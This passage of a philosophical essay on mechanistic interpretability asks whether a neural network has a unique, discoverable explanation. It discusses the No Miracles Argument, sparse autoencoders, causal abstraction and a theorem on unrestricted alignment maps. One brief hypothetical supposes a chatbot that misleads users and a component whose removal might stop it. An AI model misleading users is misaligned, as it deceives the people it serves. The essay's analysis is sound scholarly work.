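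This matters more for Ayonrinde and Jaburi than for Harding, who offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat meeting all three criteria as enough, and they want the resulting features to belong to the network. They could answer that the task is also a fact about the network, because its developers trained it for that purpose. This answer works for a network that only classifies tissue samples, but it is less convincing for a language model that people use for thousands of purposes.

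### The No Miracles Argument, applied twice

Harding's tests concern what activations do inside a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want to say that activations correspond to things in the world, but concede that it is not clear how to establish this. They turn to the No Miracles Argument, which philosophers use to defend scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true and that the unobservable things they describe exist. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) traces the argument to Smart, who thought the success of false theories would be a coincidence, and Hilary Putnam, who thought it would be a miracle. Satellite navigation, for instance, depends on predictions from the theory of relativity. If relativity were far from the truth, the success of these predictions would be astonishing luck, so the theory is probably close to the truth.

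Ayonrinde and Jaburi first substitute the network for the theory. Networks predict new cases very well in image classification, Go, language and programming. They argue that this would be miraculous unless the networks' representations and computations at least roughly corresponded to real things and regularities. They conclude that the representations are real and that the network contains an ur-explanation.

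In the second application, a researcher's explanation takes the place of the theory and the network takes the place of the world. If the explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests under intervention, then it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation not to approximately match the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Neel Nanda and colleagues' account of a small network that does modular arithmetic as an example. They admit that some other explanations predict the activations at each layer less well, and that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

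Both applications have to avoid the base rate fallacy. Suppose that 95% of networks that capture real regularities are successful, and so are 5% of those that don't. If only 1 network in 100 captures real regularities, then 10,000 networks will include 95 successful ones that capture them and 495 successful ones that don't. A successful network therefore has only about a 16% chance of having captured real regularities.

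Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a version of the argument by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids the error by taking account of how often theories in a field succeed. In the example, if b is the share of networks that capture real regularities, the overall success rate is

0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)

If half of all networks succeed, b must be 0.5, and the chance that a successful one has captured real regularities rises to 95%. The strength of the argument therefore varies from one field to another. *The probabilistic no miracles argument* (Sprenger, 2015) reaches the same conclusion about scientific theories. Likewise, if researchers consider many candidate explanations of networks and few are correct, passing a test is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

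Pizzochero and Ratti raise a different objection in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026). The No Miracles Argument relies on a theory predicting evidence it was not built to fit. They argue that most successes of trained networks are closer to accommodation, meaning agreement with evidence used to build the model. They trained a network to detect breast cancer in images of lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on slides from another, which prepared and stained its tissue differently.

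Pizzochero and Ratti then used the network's own activations to measure how far each image from the second hospital lay from its ten nearest training images, on a scale from zero (coinciding) to one (the greatest possible distance). The median was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it misclassified. They found similarly low distances for ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters, on proteins that entered a database about five years after its training data ended. In their view, networks succeed mainly where familiar patterns recur, and training explains this without any miracle.

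A low score on their measure may reflect good generalisation as much as a familiar input, because a network that had learned to ignore staining would place images from the two hospitals close together. Explaining how a successful network came about also does not explain what makes it succeed. Similarly, a typing test at the job interview explains why everyone in an office can type, but not how any of them does it. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves describe training as a search for real patterns, meaning regularities that allow a shorter description of the data. Their objection weakens the inference from success to truth about the world, but it does little to challenge the claim that networks have internal structure.

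Some philosophers draw different conclusions from the success of networks. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, think it may favour anti-realism, since networks predict well without any theory of what exists. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, defend a weaker form of the No Miracles Argument, which anti-realists can accept. It supports only "quasi-representations", internal states that would be representations if they were about something. This may be enough for interpretability, because a researcher who wants to know why a network gives a certain output needs to find states that play a particular role in the computation, whether or not they are about the world.

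### Explaining the network and explaining the world

The cancer network also shows that "explanation" can mean an explanation of the network's behaviour or an explanation of cancer. Pizzochero and Ratti think the network learned some patterns that come from cancer and others that come from how the first hospital prepared its slides. If the network relies on the stain, an explanation of its behaviour has to mention the stain, even though the stain is not part of an explanation of cancer.

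Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the ur-explanation as an explanation of the model's behaviour, but in their appendix they describe ur-explanations as theories that become more likely to capture the true structure of the world as models predict better. The first application of the No Miracles Argument supports at most a claim about the world. A thermometer's success shows that its mercury tracks the temperature, but the thermometer contains no account of how it works.

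Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw this distinction themselves elsewhere, separating theory about networks from theory about a subject such as proteins. Their best reply is that the two sorts of explanation overlap. If a network recognises cars by detecting wheels, detecting wheels explains its output, and wheels are also real parts of cars. This is reasonable for the network's successes, but an explanation of its behaviour must also cover its mistakes and shortcuts. The No Miracles Argument does not help with those, because there is no success to explain.

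The distinction also matters to scientists who hope to learn about nature from networks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) holds that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding, and that what networks learn usually remains implicit. According to one line of thought in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon only if they understand the model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, however, thinks they can learn about a phenomenon from a model they do not fully understand. If she is right, a network could help explain the world even if nobody ever found an explanation of the network.

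### From an explanation to the only explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the ur-explanation is unique. In a footnote to their definition of faithfulness, they refer readers to the appendix on the No Miracles Argument for the reasons, but the appendix only states uniqueness in one sentence at the end and gives no separate argument for it. There are at least two ways to argue for uniqueness.

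One argument is that a network has exactly one set of activations for each input, so an explanation has only one thing to match. This is true, but it shows only that the trace of activations is unique, not that the short explanation is. In the exclusive-or network, describing the middle units as OR and AND matches all eight activations, and so does describing them as counting how many inputs are on. Both descriptions are perfectly faithful by the 2025 definition.

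The other starts from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's suggestion that networks approach the true structure of the world as they improve. If there is one world, the best networks should end up with the same representations. But future convergence would not show that a present-day network has a unique explanation. Perfect success does not guarantee a single mechanism either. Both exclusive-or networks are right about every input, but only the second uses detectors for "a without b" and "b without a".

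The No Miracles Argument itself cannot fill the gap. By Bayes's theorem, a success S changes the relative probability of two explanations, E₁ and E₂, as follows:

P(E₁ | S) / P(E₂ | S) = [P(S | E₁) / P(S | E₂)] × [P(E₁) / P(E₂)]

If the two explanations make the same predictions, S is equally likely under both. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the success does not change their relative probability. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, and *Two Wrongs Make One Right* presents it as a challenge to scientific realism in general. Success can still count against explanations that predict badly, and it supports the existence of some structure behind the behaviour.

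*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how rival explanations can also arise when several mechanisms in a network are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. This threatens uniqueness less than it first appears to, because if a network has two such mechanisms, an account of either one alone is incomplete, and a single complete account would describe both.

Defenders of uniqueness can also ask for harder tests, such as the intervention that separated the OR-and-AND description from the counting one. A preference for shorter explanations might rule out more alternatives. But then which explanation remains depends on which interventions count and how researchers measure length, and those choices need justification.

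Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's concepts and purposes. They could say that the ur-explanation is still unique and that only people's versions of it vary. This is consistent, but the unique explanation is then an ideal that researchers cannot consult. It cannot help them choose between two written explanations of a network that are equally short and pass the same tests.

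## The argument that interpreters make the explanations

Critics of the Explanatory View give the interpreter a larger role than Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. Some say a network has many correct explanations, others say explanations are only tools for prediction and control, and a few say no explanation exists until somebody interprets the network.

### Assumptions built into the method

Philosophers call a finding theory-laden if it depends on the theory that researchers bring to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that all explanations of neural networks are theory-laden, and they use the sparse autoencoder as their example. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the network under study as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary during training too, so the results can look free of human preconceptions.

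In symbols, a sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a dictionary item, a fixed pattern across the layer's units, and each z is the amount of that pattern in x. Training reduces both the approximation error and the total size of the z's, so most z's are zero for any given input. Researchers then examine the dictionary items as candidate features.

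A sparse autoencoder assumes that activations are sums of patterns and that only a few patterns are present at a time. For example, a layer might have two units whose activations are always either equal, like (2, 2), or opposite, like (3, −3). A dictionary with the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes every such pair exactly, but needs both patterns each time. A dictionary with (1, 1) and (1, −1) is just as exact and needs only one, so training will favor it. But later layers might use the two activations separately, and then the first dictionary would be the better guide to how the network works.

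Some versions of the method add further assumptions. TopK autoencoders keep only the largest z's for each input, and JumpReLU autoencoders drop any z below a threshold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using either one assumes a feature seldom matters when its z is small. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), JumpReLU works best if a flat boundary can separate the activations that contain a feature from those that don't, while TopK works best if features differ in angle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) questions the more general assumption that a concept is a direction. If the values of a concept lie along a curve, a method that looks for directions will find a few whose combinations cover the curve, while a method that looks for points will find landmarks on it.

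Someone who thinks the explanation is in the network (a realist, in this sense) can reply that these assumptions are ordinary hypotheses. The curve is the same whether researchers describe it with directions or with landmarks. *Projecting Assumptions* also warns that a method may entirely miss features that do not fit its assumptions, which is possible only if those features exist in the network.

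This reply works well when researchers adopt an assumption because they think it is true of the network. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers may also adopt one because it may lead to structures that people understand more easily. An assumption chosen for that reason can produce a dictionary that is easy to understand but wrong about the network. Researchers need evidence from outside the method, such as interventions on the dictionary items, to find the mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly stays neutral on what mathematical form features take, but still requires a feature to be causally relevant to its concept.

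### How precise an explanation should be

Explanations are also value-laden, in that whether one is good depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate this with a remark that Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's Koan*, reports making repeatedly at conferences: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

Vaintrob describes two extremes of explanation and considers both silly. The coarse extreme is a table of how often each word follows the two or three words before it. This table accounts for most of the difference in prediction error between an untrained network and a Llama language model with 80 billion weights, yet it predicts text worse than far smaller language models. At the fine extreme, an explanation would have to cover every bit of noise that training left in the weights.

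It is hard to find a principled place to stop between these extremes. One proposal is to explain everything that improves the model's predictions on new text. Vaintrob's counterexample is a quotation from obscure genre fiction that fans have posted a few dozen times. A circuit that stores the quotation improves predictions on new text because the quotation appears there too, but a sensible account of the model would include only the fact that it stores many such quotations.

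None of this shows that the structure depends on the interpreter. A road map and a hiking map of the same valley leave out different things, and which is better depends on the traveller's plans, but the footpaths exist whichever map the traveller uses. Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation whose error stays within a chosen limit, ε. Here too, the interpreter chooses ε, but the network determines how quickly the length of that explanation, K(ε), falls as ε rises, given a language for writing explanations and a measure of error. If K(ε) is far below the length of a list of the weights even when ε is small, the existence claim is true of that network.

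The uniqueness claim is harder to defend, because it requires one correct description whatever the purpose. A realist could claim instead that there is one correct description for each ε. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit the researcher Nora Belrose with pointing out that the measure of error is also a choice, and two explanations of the same length could still tie.

Alternatively, some scales might suit a network better than others. Vaintrob suggests making a model gradually worse, for instance by going back to earlier stages of its training, and checking how long an experimental result persists. In the discussion below the post, Vaintrob compares this to heating hydrogen gas until its molecules break up into atoms. If a result survives damage that nobody designed with that result in mind, it probably reflects something real in the model. But Vaintrob doubts that scales separate as cleanly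 in AI as in physics, where different forces matter at temperatures many orders of magnitude apart.

### Many correct ways to divide a network

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject what they call the "One True Decomposition", the idea that there is a single right way to divide a network into parts. They compare networks with biological systems. One neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in a larger mechanism, while another explains the same firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. The choice between these descriptions depends on what the scientist wants to know, and neither is more real. Likewise, one division of a language model may be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception.

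Sparse autoencoders with different settings divide the same activations into coarser or finer features. This is often taken as a sign that the true features have not yet been found, but Williams and colleagues think researchers may be wrong to assume that only one set is true.

The biological comparison does not refute uniqueness by itself. Descriptions of cells and of ion channels are compatible, so a single complete account could include both. Divisions that cut across each other challenge uniqueness more, as when a company groups the same staff by department or by building. Williams and colleagues also have such divisions in mind.

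In the simple case of the exclusive-or network, the OR-and-AND description and the counting description translate into each other for the activations that real inputs produce. The count is h1 + h2, OR holds when the count is at least 1, and AND holds when it is 2. A realist can therefore say that these are one explanation in two notations, at least for someone interested only in those activations.

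Two divisions of a network cannot be translated into each other if they lead to conflicting predictions. Suppose one implies that switching off a certain component would stop a chatbot from misleading users, and another implies that the chatbot would carry on as before. They cannot both be right, even if they serve different purposes, and an experiment can show which is wrong. Williams and colleagues should agree, because they want researchers to judge divisions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They contrast this standard with mirroring the network's "real" structure, but a division that is wrong about the causes will eventually fail their standard. Their pluralism is therefore most plausible for divisions that all pass the same tests.

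### Explanations as instruments

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position and holds that a neural network has no single correct explanation, because the right kind of description depends on one's purposes. It nevertheless leaves much less to taste than this suggests. Researchers have to make three choices: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure the error of an answer. The error of an explanation e is then

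error(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives to q)

where D is the chosen measure. Once researchers have made the three choices, it is an objective matter which of the allowed explanations has the lowest error.

The exclusive-or network shows how the choice of questions affects the result. The table compares three explanations given earlier: OR and AND, counting, and the pair of detectors for "a without b" and "b without a".

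| Questions the explanation must answer | Explanations that make no errors |
|---|---|
| What is the output for each of the four inputs? | OR and AND; counting; the pair of detectors |
| The same, and what are the activations of h1 and h2? | OR and AND; counting |
| The same, and what is the output if somebody sets h1 and h2 to any combination of 0 and 1? | OR and AND |

Adding questions can only rule explanations out, so a realist might propose asking every possible question to keep anyone's purposes from affecting the outcome. But a complete copy of the network answers every question perfectly. To get anything shorter, researchers have to restrict the explanations they allow, and different purposes call for different restrictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also acknowledges that a researcher could make the three choices so that a favourite explanation wins. It proposes that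 researchers report these choices to readers.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that a good theory has to be right about what people can observe, and that scientists can use it without believing in the unobservable things it mentions. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to sparse autoencoders. Researchers could use the features to predict and steer a model without claiming that the features are the model's own concepts.

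Constructive empiricism suits electrons better than features, because nobody can see an electron, whereas researchers can read any activation in a network and set it to any value. They cannot simply read off whether a pattern of activations is one of the variables the network computes with, but interventions provide evidence about that. A constructive empiricist can decline to call the pattern a concept, but still has to accept that changing it changes the output.

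Joshi and colleagues themselves lean towards structuralism, the view that science discovers relations rather than the nature of the things related. On this view, when two sets of coordinates describe the same points, what matters is what stays the same in both. Joshi and colleagues add that what researchers can learn depends on how they can interact with a network. For example, two iron filings may look and weigh the same although only one is magnetised, and nobody can tell them apart without a magnet. This is a sound point about evidence, but it does not show that the structure depends on the investigator, because the filing was magnetised before anyone tested it.

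They also argue against a purely pragmatic approach. Neel Nanda and colleagues have proposed judging interpretability by success on measurable test tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that such success is informative only if it carries over to other situations, and often it does not. Edits to a model can stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features can fail when the data change. To know when a tool will stop working, researchers need to know why it worked. This brings the pragmatist some way towards realism, because a tool that keeps working in unfamiliar cases must track something stable in the network.

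Researchers can easily mistake a useful tool for a true description. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. In a typical case, a paper refers to "the circuit" for a task when the experiment showed only that changing certain components changes the output. The ratings required judgement, and some of the wording may be only convention, but the wording often implies that there is only one circuit when nobody has tested this.

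### Explanations that emerge from model, tool and person

Interpretability methods can help produce knowledge of something without creating the thing itself. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, calls such knowledge "mediated understanding". A method might suggest that a diagnostic model relies on a certain biological sign, and researchers would then test this idea against medical evidence. Oh asks only that explanations be true within stated limits, but they are still explanations about a real disease.

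Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) argue in *Emergent, not Immanent* that an explanation emerges when a model, a tool, a person and a context come together. They deny that explanations already exist in the model for someone to discover.

Their argument relies on agential realism, a theory by Karen Barad that grew out of Niels Bohr's work on quantum physics. When particles pass through two narrow slits, bands appear on a screen behind them, but the bands vanish if the apparatus detects which slit each particle went through. Bohr concluded that what physicists observe depends on the measuring apparatus. As Morreale and colleagues present it, Barad's theory extends this idea to all knowledge: the observer, the instrument and the object are not separate things until a particular act of observation draws boundaries between them. For neural networks, they infer that there is "no stable edge detector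 neuron", only an activation that seems related to edges because of what people already know and the conventions they follow. They write each partial interpretation as

δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ)

where M is the model, A the apparatus, H the human and C the context. D stands for the process that combines them, and an explanation comes from comparing several of the resulting δ's.

Interventions are a difficult case for this account. Copying a 0 into h2 on the input (1,1) flips the exclusive-or network's output, whether a student, a professor or an unattended script does it. A defender of agential realism could fairly answer that the theory does not let people obtain whatever result they like. Two physicists with the same slits and detectors see the same pattern, so a result may depend on the apparatus without depending on the person.

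But accepting this answer means giving up much of the claim about interpreters. If H and C can change while the result of an intervention stays the same, the result depends only on M and A. M has no subscript in the formula, so the same model appears in every interpretation. A different intervention may give a different result, but the weights determine what each intervention would do, including those that nobody ever tries.

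Bohr's reason for tying the object to the apparatus also doesn't apply to neural networks. Physicists cannot detect which slit each particle goes through and still see the interference bands, but researchers can record every activation in a network without changing any of them. They can then run the same input again with an intervention and compare the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that observations of networks are exact and experiments perfectly repeatable, which is true of few other objects of science.

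Some arguments in *Emergent, not Immanent* seem to presuppose a structure that exists before interpretation. Morreale and colleagues complain that the simplified copies researchers study do not show "the model's actual logic", which implies that the model has one. They also cite the theorist Beatrice Fazi, who argues that the abstractions of humans and machines have no common measure. If Fazi is right, the intelligibility claim is very hard to defend, but machines do have abstractions of their own.

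Morreale and colleagues illustrate their approach with an imagined interface for a system that generates music. A developer varies the songs in the training data and finds that requests for "sacred" music produce organs and choirs only when the data include songs from a particular region. People might disagree about what this implies about sacredness, but any developer with the same data could check whether it happens.

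The critics are more convincing about the names people give to features. In one of their examples, researchers at Anthropic had grouped several features of a language model under the label "Michael Jordan". Some of these features respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to the basketball player. Anyone who switches the group off will see the same change in the model's output, but that change does not determine what the group should be called. The researchers chose the label, and it can be misleading even if all their measurements are correct.

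## What mathematics shows about existence, uniqueness and search

Both sides of the dispute accept that an intervention can show that an explanation is wrong. It is less clear whether interventions can ever single out one explanation as right. Proving anything about this requires an exact definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, and a widely used one is causal abstraction.

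### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables with a rule for each one that calculates its value from the values of others. A network fits this definition, and so does an algorithm, which usually has far fewer variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if some translation τ, from states of the network to states of the algorithm, satisfies

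τ(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

The exclusive-or network outputs 1 when h1 − h2 is greater than 0.5. The algorithm "OR but not AND" has two intermediate variables, and the translation maps h1 to OR and h2 to AND. On the input (1,1), copying a 0 into h2 changes the network's output to 1. Setting AND to false does the same to the algorithm's output, so the two agree in this case.

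An interchange intervention replaces an activation in the network with the one from a run on another input. The researcher makes the matching change to the algorithm, and interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each middle unit, and "OR but not AND" agrees with the network on all of them.

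The rival algorithm, which detects "a without b" and "b without a" and outputs 1 when either is true, does worse. Suppose the translation maps h1 to "a without b" and h2 to "b without a". When the researcher copies h1 from (0,1) into a run on (0,0), the network gives 1, but the algorithm gives 0 because "a without b" is false for (0,1). The network and the algorithm agree on 10 of the 16 input pairs for h1, an accuracy of 62.5%.

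In a trained network, a variable may be spread across many units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. They read the algorithm's variables from these numbers. To intervene, they change one of the numbers, run the map backwards, and put the resulting activations into the network. The simplest map leaves the activations unchanged. A linear map makes each new number a weighted sum of the activations, and a non-linear map can be any reversible function.

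### Rocks that run programs

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) discussed a similar problem before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. They argued that on a naive definition of running a program, nearly any physical system runs nearly any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different states. If someone labels the first state "start", the second "add 2 and 2" and the third "print 4", the rock goes through the steps of the program in order.

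David Chalmers replied that the labels must also hold in cases that did not happen. If the program would have printed 5 for the inputs 2 and 3, some change to the rock should have led it to the state labelled "print 5". Chalmers also required the program's separate variables to correspond to separate parts of the system, with matching causal relations between them. Causal abstraction meets both demands because it matches variables to parts and tests the match by intervening. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend it as an account of what it is to run an algorithm.

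### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that these demands do not rule out trivial matches if researchers may use any alignment map. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. Every layer is input-injective: different inputs always produce different activations, so no information about the input is lost.
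3. Every layer is output-surjective: for each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces it.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network already performs the task correctly.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network is an abstraction of it under some alignment map, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. So if a network adds numbers and there are many ways to do addition, interchange interventions cannot show which one the network uses.

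The exclusive-or network violates the second assumption. Its middle units have the same activations for (0,1) as for (1,0), so no map of that layer, however complicated, can recover whether a is on without b. The rival algorithm therefore fails under every map. A network that discards information cannot implement any algorithm that needs it later.

Adding the idle unit h3, which matches input a but has no effect on the output, gives the layer a different set of activations for each of the four inputs. The rival algorithm can then succeed. The table gives a working alignment map. The first three columns are the new numbers, and the fourth shows the activations the map pairs with them.

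| "a without b" | "b without a" | Spare number | h1, h2, h3 | Network's output | Source of this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Input (0,0) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Input (0,1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | Input (1,0) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Input (1,1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 1 | Intervention only |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | Intervention only |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 1 | Intervention only |
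| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 1 | Intervention only |

The output is 1 exactly when at least one of the first two numbers is 1, as the rival algorithm requires, so accuracy is 100%. The first four rows only relabel states that inputs produce. The last four rows cover mixtures that arise when a researcher copies a number from one run into another. No input produces these mixtures, so the map can pair them with any unused activations that give the right output, such as 3, 0, 0.

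The proof by Sutter and colleagues follows the same pattern one layer at a time. Because no information about the input is lost, the map can store all of it in each of the new numbers, including the value of any variable in the algorithm. Because every output is reachable, unused activations are always available to pair with a mixture. Whoever builds the map must first work out the algorithm's output for each mixture, so the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

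The theorem's assumptions are fairly realistic for ordinary networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are almost certain to be input-injective before training if the arithmetic is exact. Output-surjectivity can fail in a language model with a very large vocabulary, though in practice such models seem able to produce every word.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

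The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be found by training alignment maps on examples of interventions. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks.

In one task, hierarchical equality, a network receives four objects and must classify whether the first two have the same relation (same or different) as the last two. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to do this with over 99% accuracy. They then tested how well the networks' layers matched an algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. With linear maps, the algorithm matched the early layers well but the third layer much less well, which would normally suggest that the network has finished using the results of the pair checks by then. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly.

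They then repeated the test on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most complex map still scored over 80%, while guessing between two answers would score about 50%.

The other task, indirect object identification, was tested on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Given a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With an eight-layer map, accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. After full training, it was lower in the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

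An untrained model does not work out who received the mango, but its activations carry traces of the sentence that a powerful enough map can use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the same point about probes with an analogy. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Researchers hoped that interventions would avoid this problem, but it remains when the map is unrestricted, because the map can both read the traces and write in whatever activations produce the right answer.

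Another result is more favorable to realism. Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model at successive stages of training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, but maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's.

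Each type of map was as powerful at the start of training as at the end, so the improvement must come from the model. Early on, the map had to do most of the computation needed to identify the right name. By the end, a much simpler map was enough because the model did most of that computation. This supports the existence claim, since training created structure that the random weights lacked. The complexity of the simplest adequate map is a rough measure of that structure. The result is weaker evidence for uniqueness, because a second algorithm might also have become easier to match during training, and Sutter and colleagues tested only one on this task.

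### Which maps to allow

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, and there is a good mechanical reason to favour linear ones. Each unit first takes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, so a variable that is a weighted sum of those activations is available to the next layer in one step. A variable that takes eight layers of calculation to extract is much less accessible to the rest of the network.

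Linear maps have also worked well. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match the hierarchical-equality algorithm to single units of a trained network, but could match it after rotating a layer's activations. They add that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a language model trained on ordinary text. However, they cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols using a non-linear scheme, which a search limited to linear maps would miss. Each symbol had its own direction, and the size of the activation along that direction recorded the symbol's position.

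Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A strict limit on the maps may hide structure that is in the model, while a loose one lets in structure that the map has supplied. They lean towards linear maps in the language-model experiment because those maps followed the model's own performance, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

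Nor does a linear limit guarantee a unique answer. In the exclusive-or network with the idle unit, let

x = h3 − h2

y = h1 − h3

and keep h2 as the spare number. On the four inputs, x is 1 only for "a without b" and y is 1 only for "b without a". The output depends on h1 − h2, which equals x + y, so it is 1 whenever x or y is 1. The rival algorithm therefore gets 100% under a simple linear map. A realist can exclude this map because it relies on a unit that does nothing, and that seems right. But this is an additional rule, and in a large network many units have some small effect, so it would be harder to apply.

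Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a different solution. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, in the minimal sense that the map would let a researcher control the network's output. But they argue that not every true statement of this kind explains something. People usually want to know what a system will do in cases they have not yet seen, so a good explanation has to predict those cases. For example, a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down.

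The experiments show that this test can detect a bad match. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

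Predictive success is a better reason to prefer an explanation than a taste for linear functions, because experiments can test it. But researchers still choose which new cases to predict, and Geiger and colleagues accept that good explanations depend on people's goals. Two explanations could also predict all the new cases equally well. The theorem therefore refutes the argument that passing every interchange intervention is enough to make an explanation unique, but it doesn't rule out uniqueness, since someone may still justify a stricter test that only one explanation passes.

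### When two explanations count as one

A rival explanation is a problem for uniqueness only if it differs in more than notation. The OR-and-AND and counting explanations of the exclusive-or network, for example, might be the same explanation written in two ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

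By this standard the two explanations differ. A network could have a single middle unit whose activation is a + b, and later layers that check whether this equals 1. It would implement the count, but it would have no separate parts for OR and AND, so nobody could change one without affecting the other. But the criterion depends on which maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva cite the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as the extreme case. If maps are unrestricted, an interpretation can fit so many networks that it contains almost no information about them. Sun and Toneva also accept that one circuit has many valid interpretations at different levels of detail.

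Their practical test compares networks without identifying the algorithm they use. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour, then check whether one network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means the test cannot distinguish the networks.

To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On indirect object identification, language models from the same family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, and models from different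 families averaged 0.13, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

These scores are hard to explain if an algorithm is only something an interpreter reads into a network, because the test never uses an interpreter's description. But the test measures only linear resemblance, and that restriction still needs a justification. The test shows that two networks work in the same way, but not that only one description of how they work is correct.

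### Whether unusual behaviour must have a reason

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues concerns uniqueness, but other mathematical results bear on the existence claim. Some of these, which Geiger and colleagues compare with that theorem, show that any system that performs certain tasks well must have an internal structure corresponding to its environment. But these results do not limit how complicated the correspondence can be, so they do not guarantee a short description.

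A conjecture proposed by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, comes closer. The center's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because it would be an outrageous coincidence if the digits appeared unequally for no reason. Gowers's general principle is that apparently outrageous coincidences happen for a reason.

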